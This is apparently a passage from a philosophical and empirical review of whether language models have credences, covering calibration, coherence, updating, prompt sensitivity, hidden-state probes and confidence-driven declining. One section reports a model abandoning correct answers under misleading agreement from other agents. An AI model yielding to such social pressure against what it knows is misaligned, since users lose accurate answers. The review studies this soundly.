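|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, but it also had the worst Brier score and only half the resolution of sampling agreement. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so always stating 28% would have given a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence came closer to that score than the other signals did. Calibration error also depended on the number of bins. Using 10 instead of 15 lowered the probe's error from 0.050 to 0.034.

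Even the good calibration of stated confidence was partly due to the researchers, who had rescaled the confidence values separately for each combination of model and question set. After rescaling, stated confidence stayed at or below 50% in nine of the ten combinations that contributed to the table. The rescaling may also account for some of its resolution, because it can assign higher values to combinations where the model was more accurate overall. Before rescaling, stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the probe's output. Afterwards the correlation was 0.83, mostly because some combinations were harder than others.

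The audit's other results also call for caution. Three ways of asking for confidence (a percentage, a label, and a choice to answer or pass) had correlations between −0.07 and 0.25, below the minimum of 0.60 the researchers had required. The pretrained model used essentially two of the five labels, so the researchers couldn't compare its stated confidence with that of its post-trained version. In 12 of 24 combinations, the probe did no better at the earliest layer where it worked than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. The audit covers one family of small models, so larger models may have better stated confidence, and the 842 questions come from only 10 of its 30 combinations. But the audit shows that the signal with the lowest calibration error can be the least informative.

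### Which patterns would count as evidence?

A model can have credences without being calibrated. Many people are overconfident, but we don't conclude that they have no degrees of belief. A poorly calibrated model might likewise have credences that are too high, or accurate credences that it reports badly.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a set of numbers is coherent enough to be credences. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on two-step questions. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole answer should never exceed confidence in the second step once the first is given. When confidence was measured by agreement among 16 sampled answers, it broke this rule on 31% of questions. Some of these cases may be noise from the small sample, but changes that reduced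 calibration error elsewhere in the study did not reduce such violations.

The most persuasive evidence would be high resolution and low calibration error on new kinds of questions, with no rescaling fitted to the answers and no market price or similar forecast in the prompt. Neither the wording of the questions nor their difficulty for people should predict the model's errors. GPT-3's results on questions with several right answers meet part of this standard, but the simple rule did almost as well. The ConfTuner results on trivia meet another part, although we don't know how much of the model's confidence depends on the type of question.

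Such a pattern would best support the theory that a system's credences are whichever degrees of confidence make the most sense of its behavior and evidence. Those degrees would explain why the model's numbers rise and fall with its accuracy, and the explanation would be stronger if they also predicted its decisions. The pattern would also meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion, which a Brier score measures directly, but it would not test their other criteria of coherence, uniformity and use.

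For a functionalist, good calibration would show that information about correctness reaches the model's output. That information would be a credence only if it also affected what the model does next, such as whether it looks up an answer. If credences are thoughts about evidential probability, the model's forecasts should also change by the right amount when it reads new evidence. On the betting theory, good calibration would not be enough. A model could state 90% for answers that are right 90% of the time, but its credence in them would not be 0.9 if it refused every bet on them.

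## Does a model have a credence if its number changes with the prompt?

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 in one conversation and its negation 0.5 in another. These add up to 1.2, whereas a rational person's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. There are good arguments that such numbers are defective, but those arguments don't show that a system that produces them has no credences.

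### Why credences should be coherent

On the betting theory, someone with a credence of 0.7 in $p$ will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if $p$ is true. If she also has a credence of 0.5 in not-$p$, she will pay up to 50 cents for the opposite bet. Together the bets cost $1.20, and exactly one of them returns a dollar, so she loses 20 cents whether or not $p$ is true. If her credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit by buying both bets from her at her own prices. Ramsey and de Finetti used such examples, now called Dutch books. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, state the general result that a Dutch book against someone exists exactly when their credences violate the rules of probability.

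She could avoid the loss by refusing one of the bets, and a language model has no money to lose. Defenders of the argument usually reply that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency in how she values the bets. Together the two bets are certain to return a dollar, so they are worth a dollar, but she values them at $1.20.

Another argument doesn't mention bets. We can measure the inaccuracy of her two credences by adding up their Brier scores, where lower is better. If $p$ is true, she scores $(1-0.7)^2 + (0-0.5)^2 = 0.34$. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 do better in either case:

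| Credences in $p$ and not-$p$ | Score if $p$ is true | Score if $p$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

She can therefore see that her credences are worse than another pair without knowing whether $p$ is true. Li, He and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Calibration* that, under a proper scoring rule, for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that scores better whatever is true.

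This argument applies only to states that are supposed to be accurate. Hofweber and colleagues think this is why some language models are required to be coherent and others are not. People learn from a world without contradictions, but a pretrained model learns from text full of them, so requiring coherence would conflict with its task of predicting that text. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet a standard that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

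Systems with credences and systems without them can both produce incoherent numbers, so we can't tell from the incoherence whether a model has credences. It does make it harder to say what the model's credences are, if it has any.

### Do models' probabilities fit together?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in ways similar to people's. When they asked for the same judgment repeatedly, the answers varied most for probabilities near the middle of the scale. People show this pattern too, and it could come from estimating a probability from a sample of cases. If someone recalls ten similar cases and reports how often the event happened, their answers will vary most when the event happens in about half of all such cases.

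Zhu and Griffiths connect their results to a theory on which people draw a few such samples and then adjust the result towards 0.5. On this theory, coherent beliefs can produce incoherent reports. If each report moves a tenth of the way towards 0.5, three rival claims that each have a credence of 1/3 are reported at 0.35, and the reports add up to 1.05. Reports about a claim and its negation would still add up to 1 on average.

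Li and colleagues ran a more detailed test on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 cases in which exactly one of three labels is correct. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it or do neither. In separate requests, they asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two labels applied.

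| Source of the probabilities | Average error for a label and its negation | Average sum for the three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, stated confidence | 0.122 | 1.03 |

Random variation between repeated requests would account for an error of only about 0.013 in Jev's case. The theory that reports shift towards 0.5 explains part of the rest. Jev's average for "the label is X" was 0.380 instead of 1/3, and its average for "the label is Y or Z" was 0.624 instead of 2/3. A shift of 28% of the way towards 0.5 would produce almost exactly these numbers. But it would also give about 0.62 for "the label is not X", and Jev's average there was 0.674, so the wording of the question also had an effect.

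Qwen's token probabilities favored "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Its stated confidences in a statement and its negation erred in the opposite direction, adding up to slightly more than 1 on average. The same network produced both sets of numbers, so Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how researchers extract a probability.

Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site, either in separate conversations or in a single one. With separate conversations, for almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book. When the questions came in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

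If a model has just given a claim 70% and that answer is still in its context, it needs only subtraction to give the negation 30%. Coherence within a conversation therefore shows that the model can apply the rules of probability, but not that it had a credence before the first question. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models lack a common representation that persists across conversations.

However, newer models can be coherent even when they can't see their other answers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability:

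$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to a news source being careful. It gives the source's report probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its overall probability for the report should then be $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$. Potash gave models records from which to infer hidden facts like whether a source is careful, asked for each probability in a separate call, and measured the gap between the direct answer and the one calculated from the other probabilities.

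Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings, to find out whether the gap was noise. If $r_{ik}$ is the gap for question $i$ in wording $k$, then

$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik},$$

where $e_{ik}$ varies with the wording and $\mu_i$ is the part that stays. Averaging over many wordings would remove the noise but leave $\mu_i$. The table gives results for five of the models in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The last two columns are typical sizes of $e_{ik}$ and $\mu_i$.

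| Model | Average gap | Noise from rewording | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's persistent gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of GLM's incoherence would therefore disappear if we averaged over wordings, while Gemini's would remain. The two most coherent models missed coherence by less than 2 percentage points on average.

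These results are the best evidence here that models can have coherent opinions, but the task made coherence easier. Every prompt contained all the relevant evidence, and some contained every probability needed, so a model could calculate the same answer from scratch each time. All seven models were nearly perfect on synthetic problems of that kind. Gaps were much larger when the evidence was verbal and the claim combined several linked facts, reaching 0.80 for Haiku. Filbry and colleagues' forecasting questions required models to supply their own estimates, which is a harder test of whether a model brings the same credence to each conversation.

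### Do they follow the evidence?

A credence should also change with new evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The odds between two hypotheses should be multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pretrained models with up to about 15 billion parameters. For example, it measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" raised a model's probability that a speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. It then compared that change with the one implied by the probabilities the model gave that sentence when the speaker was a fan of each author.

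The actual and implied changes correlated at between 0.48 and 0.74 in the ten models that Imran and colleagues report in detail, and larger models generally did better. But every model changed its odds too little. The fitted slope for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.457, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 would multiply them by only about 1.9. These are string probabilities, so they most directly describe what a speaker will write next. Imran and colleagues leave open whether these probabilities match the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

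Small models also respond too little to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item. They compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model changed its forecast in the same direction as people, or left it unchanged when they did, in only 34% of cases. When asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, it agreed with people in 49% of cases. The model could apparently extract more from the news than its two stated probabilities showed.

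Models update their probabilities much better when they reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues had models identify invented proteins from a series of experiments, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, models soon diverged from the correct answer. Recent models with reasoning matched it almost exactly, and their remaining errors were in arithmetic. In a game of twenty questions, the researchers compared a model's probabilities with those implied by its own judgments about each answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. So a model's ability to update correctly may depend on how much computation it does before giving a number.

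Credences should also stay the same when no new evidence arrives. A rational person can't expect their credence to rise tomorrow, because that expectation would be a reason to raise it today. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model's own answers gave it no new evidence about the world, so the drift was an effect of the text in the prompt.

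### How far the wording moves the number

Some apparent effects of wording are partly noise. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, paraphrasing a question changed sampling agreement by 0.163 on average, but each agreement figure came from only 16 answers. If a model gave its most likely answer half the time under both wordings, the figures from two sets of 16 would differ by 0.14 on average by chance. Stated confidence changed by only 0.025, because the model nearly always reported being close to certain.

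*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measured how much models' stated probabilities vary when a prompt is repeated and when it is changed. Across repeats of the same prompt, the average standard deviation was 0.097. Telling the model that squared error would determine its score changed the probabilities by 0.123 (root mean square). Two answers to the same prompt would typically differ by about 0.14, so this change is not clear evidence that the added information mattered. The Llama model's probabilities, however, changed by 0.218, more than such noise would explain.

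The answer format has larger effects. When Li and colleagues asked about one label alone instead of offering all three as options, the label's probability changed by 0.09 for Jev and by 0.13 for Qwen's token probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on a difficult ten-option exam and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probabilities for the same answers. Ghosh and colleagues' audit found weak correlations between formats, which is further evidence that different formats don't measure one stable quantity in small models.

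Wording can also change the answer itself. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that, on one classification task, accuracy under the best and worst of four wordings differed by 3 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 50 for Mistral-7B. If a model outputs "positive" after one wording and "negative" after another, its two confidence figures are about different propositions, so the difference between them doesn't show how much a credence has changed.

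The order of questions and information can also change a model's number. *Ask WhAI* (2025) had a model play a pediatrician who consulted a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a rheumatologist, and found that the model's belief scores depended on the order of the consultations. The final credence can reasonably differ if the order affects what the specialists say, but otherwise it should be the same.

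Pressure from others produces the largest changes. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

Other people's opinions are evidence, so some change is reasonable. But someone with a credence of 0.99 should drop to 0.5 only after seeing evidence that is 99 times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right, and the opinions of a few mistaken colleagues are seldom that strong. The model's credence may have been much lower than its perfect agreement suggested, or it may have given the evidence too much weight. It may also have gone along with the group without changing its credence, as people sometimes do.

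How easily a belief changes is partly separate from how strong it is, as Lewis's coin examples showed. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this with probes in 12 models. They call a belief stable to the extent that it stays above a threshold when they add, one at a time, other statements the model doesn't reject. A model may give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and topic, less stable beliefs changed more under repeated challenges in conversation than more stable beliefs of equal probability. So a number that changes when the model is challenged may still have reflected a credence, but one with little support from the model's other beliefs.

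### What a spread of numbers could mean

Suppose a model gives the same claim 60%, 70% and 80% under three wordings that ask the same thing without hinting at an answer. It may have a single credence of about 70% that it reports with some error, much as a bathroom scale gives different readings on an uneven floor. Or each prompt may cause the model to form a new, short-lived credence, in which case all three reports would be accurate. The second explanation fits the view that credences belong to a persona within a conversation, and not to the network's fixed parameters.

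The model may instead have an imprecise credence that covers the whole range from 0.6 to 0.8. Or its credence may be indeterminate, meaning that several precise credences fit everything about the model equally well and nothing makes one of them correct. Finally, the model may have no credence in the claim and produce a plausible percentage whenever someone asks for one.

People's judgments shift with wording as well. Support theory, a psychological theory described by Li and colleagues, predicts that people's probabilities for three or more rival possibilities add up to more than 1, and that people find an event more likely when a description lists the ways it could happen. Jev showed the first pattern, but gave lower probabilities when the question listed the alternatives. We don't usually conclude from such effects in people that they have no degrees of belief, because their answers still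 respond to evidence and help predict what they do.

But people can also answer questions on which they have little or no prior opinion. In a survey in Cincinnati in the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third of respondents offered an opinion on it. So a fluent answer is weak evidence that a person or a model already had an opinion.

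### Imprecise credences and dilation

Philosophers introduced imprecise credences for cases in which the evidence seems too thin to justify any single number. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin described a woman invited to bet on tennis matches. She knows the players in one match are equally good, but knows nothing about the players in another. A credence of 0.5 that a given player will win seems right for the first match but arbitrary for the second. On the imprecise view, we should represent her opinion about the second match by a set of probability functions, whose probabilities that a given player will win might range from 0.1 to 0.9.

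Every function in the set obeys the rules of probability, so if the values for $p$ range from 0.6 to 0.8, those for not-$p$ must range from 0.2 to 0.4. On a common account, someone with this range will buy a one-dollar bet on $p$ for less than 60 cents and sell one for more than 80 cents. At prices in between, she may have no preference between buying and selling. Raising the price from 70 to 71 cents need not give her a preference, whereas someone with a precise credence of 0.7, who found 70 cents exactly fair, would prefer to sell at 71 cents.

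A well-known problem for this view is dilation, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analyzed in 1993. Suppose she knows that a coin is fair, so her credence in heads is exactly 0.5. Her credence in an unrelated claim $p$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who has seen the coin now tells her that it landed heads if and only if $p$ is true. For a function that gives $p$ the probability $c$, the new probability of heads is

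$$\frac{0.5c}{0.5c + 0.5(1-c)} = c.$$

Her credence in heads therefore widens from 0.5 to the range between 0.1 and 0.9. If she had learned instead that the coin landed heads if and only if $p$ is *false*, the probability of heads would be $1-c$, which has the same range. One of these two claims must be true, so she knew in advance that learning which one would leave her with a less definite opinion about heads.

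Critics such as Roger White regard this dilation as a sign that imprecise credences are irrational. James Joyce and other defenders reply that the spread is appropriate, because the news ties the coin to something she has almost no evidence about. Even if the critics are right, a model could still have imprecise credences.

An imprecise credence is a single state that contains a whole range of probabilities, so varying answers across prompts don't by themselves show that a model has one. A model that writes 60% in one conversation and 80% in another may be in a precise state each time. Noise around a single credence also produces a range, as do habits for completing different kinds of sentence, even if the model has no opinion. The observed range depends on which wordings the researcher tries, and adding more can only widen it.

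### Telling the possibilities apart

Averaging over many fair wordings is a useful first test. If a model reports one credence with unbiased errors, its averages for related claims should converge on coherent values. Potash's results for Opus fit this pattern, although the margin of error allows a persistent gap of up to 0.14. The results for Gemini don't fit. Even averages that converge don't prove that a model has a single credence, because short-lived credences could also scatter evenly around a central value.

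Another test is whether evidence moves the numbers together. If a model gives 60%, 70% and 80% under three wordings of the same question, evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true should raise them to about 86%, 90% and 94%. If it does, something in the model responds to the evidence under every wording. If the numbers stay the same or move in unrelated directions, they are poor candidates for credences.

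Choices help with the remaining cases, especially those made in the same conversation as the report:

| What the model has | Choices after a wording that produced 80% |
|---|---|
| One credence of 0.7, reported with error | They fit 0.7 |
| A new credence for each prompt | They fit 0.8 |
| An imprecise credence from 0.6 to 0.8 | No settled preference at prices between 60 and 80 cents |
| An indeterminate credence | Several precise credences explain them equally well |
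| No credence | No stable relation to any credence |

In the experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, one hidden quantity predicted many responses about the same case, which is some evidence for a single credence per case. But the models didn't always switch from "no" to "yes" at the probability their instructions specified. The study suggests that even less capable models have degrees of belief, though they may not hold them directly as probabilities. If so, a stated 80% could be a distorted report of an internal state that stays the same across requests.

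That experiment didn't vary the wording of a single request to see whether the model's choices shifted with its stated probability. Researchers could test this by asking for a probability in one of many fair wordings, then offering the model the same bet on the claim each time. They would need to hide the stated number from the model before offering the bet, since otherwise it could choose to match that number. If the wording changed the number but not the choice, it probably affected only the report. If the choice changed by a matching amount, the wording probably changed the credence itself.

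## Do hidden-state probes read a credence or predict accuracy from outside?

If a prompt can change the number a model reports without changing the credence behind it, we might do better to read the credence from the model's hidden states. A probe trained on those states can often predict whether the model's answer is right, but its output may be the researchers' estimate rather than the model's, because the probe combines information from the model with information from the researchers who trained it.

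### How a probe gets its number

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

To find the weights $w$, researchers ask the model many questions and record a hidden state for each. They label the state 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An algorithm then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe's outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The model does not change. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a separate probe of this kind at each layer.

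The probe's output is a probability of being right only because the labels recorded which answers were right. If researchers labeled the same states by whether the question mentions the year 2025, the same training procedure would produce a probability that the question mentions 2025. The output also depends on which training examples researchers keep. If a probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers gives a state 0.5, then training it on four right answers for every wrong one would ideally raise the bias $b$ by $\ln 4$ and give the same state 0.8. The model is the same in both cases, so the two numbers can't both be its credence.

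By analogy, a doctor who has studied brain scans of people answering quiz questions may be able to tell from a new patient's scan that the next answer has a 70% chance of being wrong. That 70% is the doctor's credence, based on earlier scans and an answer key, and the patient may feel certain. To show the patient's own doubt, the scan would have to pick up a state that makes the patient hesitate or check the answer, not just signs of tiredness.

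### What trained readouts can predict

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. They trained the whole network, not just the new output, so training may have created a signal that the original network lacked.

The table shows results for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. The score is the chance that P(IK) is higher for a question the model usually gets right than for one it usually gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

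| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school math | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) generalized to new subjects to some extent, but was often badly calibrated on them. It also responded to a kind of evidence that was absent from its training. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the prompt also included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. A credence should respond to evidence in this way, but this would be a credence that the model can answer the question, not that the answer is Idaho.

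P(IK) might also measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. So P(IK) contained only a little information about the particular model.

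Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on hidden states to judge whether statements were true, including statements the model had generated itself. The title claims more than such a result can show, because a classifier can separate true statements from false ones even if the model knows nothing about the difference. Two other results give reason for doubt. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment with the word "not", the accuracy of similar probes fell to around chance on common facts. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that their error detectors worked well on the type of data used to train them but failed to generalize across datasets. A model might encode truth differently in different subjects, or each detector might have learned cues that go with errors in one subject only.

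Probes can still detect errors that a model doesn't report. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong result planted in an earlier step. Probes almost perfectly distinguished prompts with a planted error from those without one, scoring above 0.98. When the models had to state their confidence, they gave one of two extreme values, and their error rate was about the same at both.

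However, the same probes were close to chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models encode the error without using that information. This is plausible, but a probe that gives nearly every planted error a score close to 1 has little room to distinguish the errors a model will recover from and those it won't. The result shows that a probe for the proposition "there is a mistake above" can be useless for the different proposition "my answer will be wrong".

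### What else could explain the prediction?

A probe may predict accuracy from features of the question that the model's hidden states encode. Questions about obscure prizes, for example, are hard, and a classifier trained only on the wording of questions could learn this. Probes should therefore be compared with such a classifier, which sometimes does about as well.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether the hidden states of three models predicted right answers better than baselines that used the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved prediction on a set of 784 questions by only 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two other sets. Llama's probe also kept about 81% of its advantage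 over always guessing the more common label when Kazei moved it between datasets without retraining, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B did not transfer well. Kazei notes that Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have produced the stronger signal. These differences are a good reason not to assume that a result for one model holds for others.

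*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a simple rule based on length beat two probes in all 20 runs of one evaluation. Comparing two answers to the same question is a better way to control for differences between questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that features of the visible text predicted accuracy across different questions about as well as the hidden states did, but that a probe still had some ability to identify the right one of two answers to the same question.

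Shuffling the labels also tests whether a probe can score well when there is no signal. Each hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B contains 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe that used them all could almost always fit any labels for 784 questions perfectly, including random ones. Researchers therefore test probes on questions they left out of training. If they shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole procedure, the score on those questions should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has leaked between the two sets or the researchers have picked the best of many noisy results. Kazei compressed each state to 16 numbers, which reduces overfitting, and warns that choosing the best of 29 layers can still produce a small apparent advantage when there is no signal. Shuffled labels would show how large that false advantage is.

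Another control uses the hidden states of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, either from the model's own states or from those of another model reading the same question. Both kinds of probe did about equally well on full test sets, partly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On questions where the models differed in correctness, using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict correctness directly. When the answers were hidden, each predicted the other's accuracy about as well as its own.

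A credence need not pass this last test. Two people with similar educations are unsure about many of the same things, so a scan of one could help predict the other's errors, but each still has credences. If a model's own states give better predictions, that is evidence that the probe has found something about what this particular model knows. Without that advantage, the probe might still be reading a credence, but we need other evidence to tell.

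### Does the model act on its confidence?

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use it by letting them decline questions. They ran four experiments with 1,000 four-option factual questions.

In the first, GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability of the option it chose, after adjusting the temperature on separate questions to improve calibration. They also used a new prompt to ask the model how confident it was. The model could not yet decline to answer, so neither number could simply reflect a decision to decline.

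In the second experiment, the same questions came with a fifth option, which was to decline. GPT-4o now answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined 56.6%. The researchers modeled the probability of declining as

$$\Pr(\text{decline}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\, c),$$

where $c$ is the confidence from the first experiment, and then added other predictors. With confidence alone, the fitted values were $\beta_0 = 2.746$ and $\beta_C = -4.871$. This predicts that GPT-4o will decline 78% of the time at a confidence of 0.3 and 16% of the time at 0.9. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia or any feature of the question's wording.

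Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, after accounting for question difficulty. The fit with confidence alone gives about 56% (2.746/4.871). The threshold is therefore uncertain, but GPT-4o clearly declined less often when its confidence was higher.

The fourth experiment gave the models an explicit threshold and told them to decline if their confidence was below it. A model that followed this instruction and had a confidence of 80% would switch from answering to declining when the threshold passed 80%. All four models switched earlier:

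| Model | Declined when free to choose | Estimated confidence at which it was equally likely to answer | Instructed threshold at which it switched, with 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

Both the confidence measured earlier and the instructed threshold affected the choices, as we would expect if the models compared the two. But Gemma rarely declined under the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one under which it always declined at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had declined only 4% of questions in the second experiment.

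Stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the other. Yet stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.53 to 0.60 across the models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities. If a signal only predicted accuracy from outside, we wouldn't expect it to influence choices beyond what a more accurate signal explains. A person's doubts can also affect what they do even when those doubts are a poor guide to their mistakes.

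### Steering Gemma

The third experiment changed the hidden states directly, so it used a model with accessible internals, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers selected 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted the average hidden state for the low-confidence questions from the average for the high-confidence questions to get a steering vector. They then added this vector to, or subtracted it from, the hidden states on 500 other questions at several strengths.

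Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence setting to 53.7% at the high-confidence setting.

Kumaran and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect of steering passed through a change in confidence, which they measured as the rise in the probability of the best answer minus the rise in the probability of declining. This change accounted for 67% of the effect. Another 26% came from what they call a policy shift, a change in how often Gemma declined at a given probability of its best answer.

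There is a serious objection to calling this a change in confidence. When the researchers sorted questions into high and low confidence, they used the probability of the best answer *minus the probability of declining*. In the high group these averaged 0.64 and 0.12, and in the low group 0.29 and 0.27. The difference between the groups is therefore

$$(0.64 - 0.12) - (0.29 - 0.27) = 0.50,$$

of which 0.35 comes from the best answer and 0.15 from declining. The vector may partly encode willingness to answer. People who have had a few drinks may attempt more quiz questions, and we can't tell from this alone whether they have become surer of their answers or just care less about mistakes.

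The 67% figure has the same problem. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it declined when declining was more probable than any answer. The supposed change in confidence is a change in the difference between these probabilities, so it was bound to explain much of the change in behavior.

Looking only at the probability of the best answer, as the estimate of the policy shift does, doesn't solve the problem, because the answers and the option to decline share a total probability of 1. Without steering, Gemma's best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and declining had 0.25. Suppose a push towards answering reduced the second figure to 0.05 and the four answers shared the difference in proportion. The best answer would then rise to

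$$0.37 \times \frac{0.95}{0.75} \approx 0.47,$$

although Gemma would favor it over the other answers no more than before. Rescaling the four answers to add up to 1 would remove this effect. Kumaran and colleagues do this when they compare the first two experiments, but not when they analyze steering.

The first experiment is better evidence against the objection, because its measures of confidence came from prompts without an option to decline and still predicted which questions the models would later decline. The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's hidden states from just before it answered in that experiment. The probes accounted for 58% of the variation in its token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. At the end of the question, before Gemma had read the options, they accounted for none of the variation in either measure. So Gemma seems to form a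 state related to confidence before anyone offers it the chance to decline.

But after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for both measures of confidence, the same hidden states still predicted whether the model would decline to answer, with a score of 0.77. The researchers leave open what this extra information is. It could be a richer form of confidence, or a tendency to avoid certain questions regardless of confidence.

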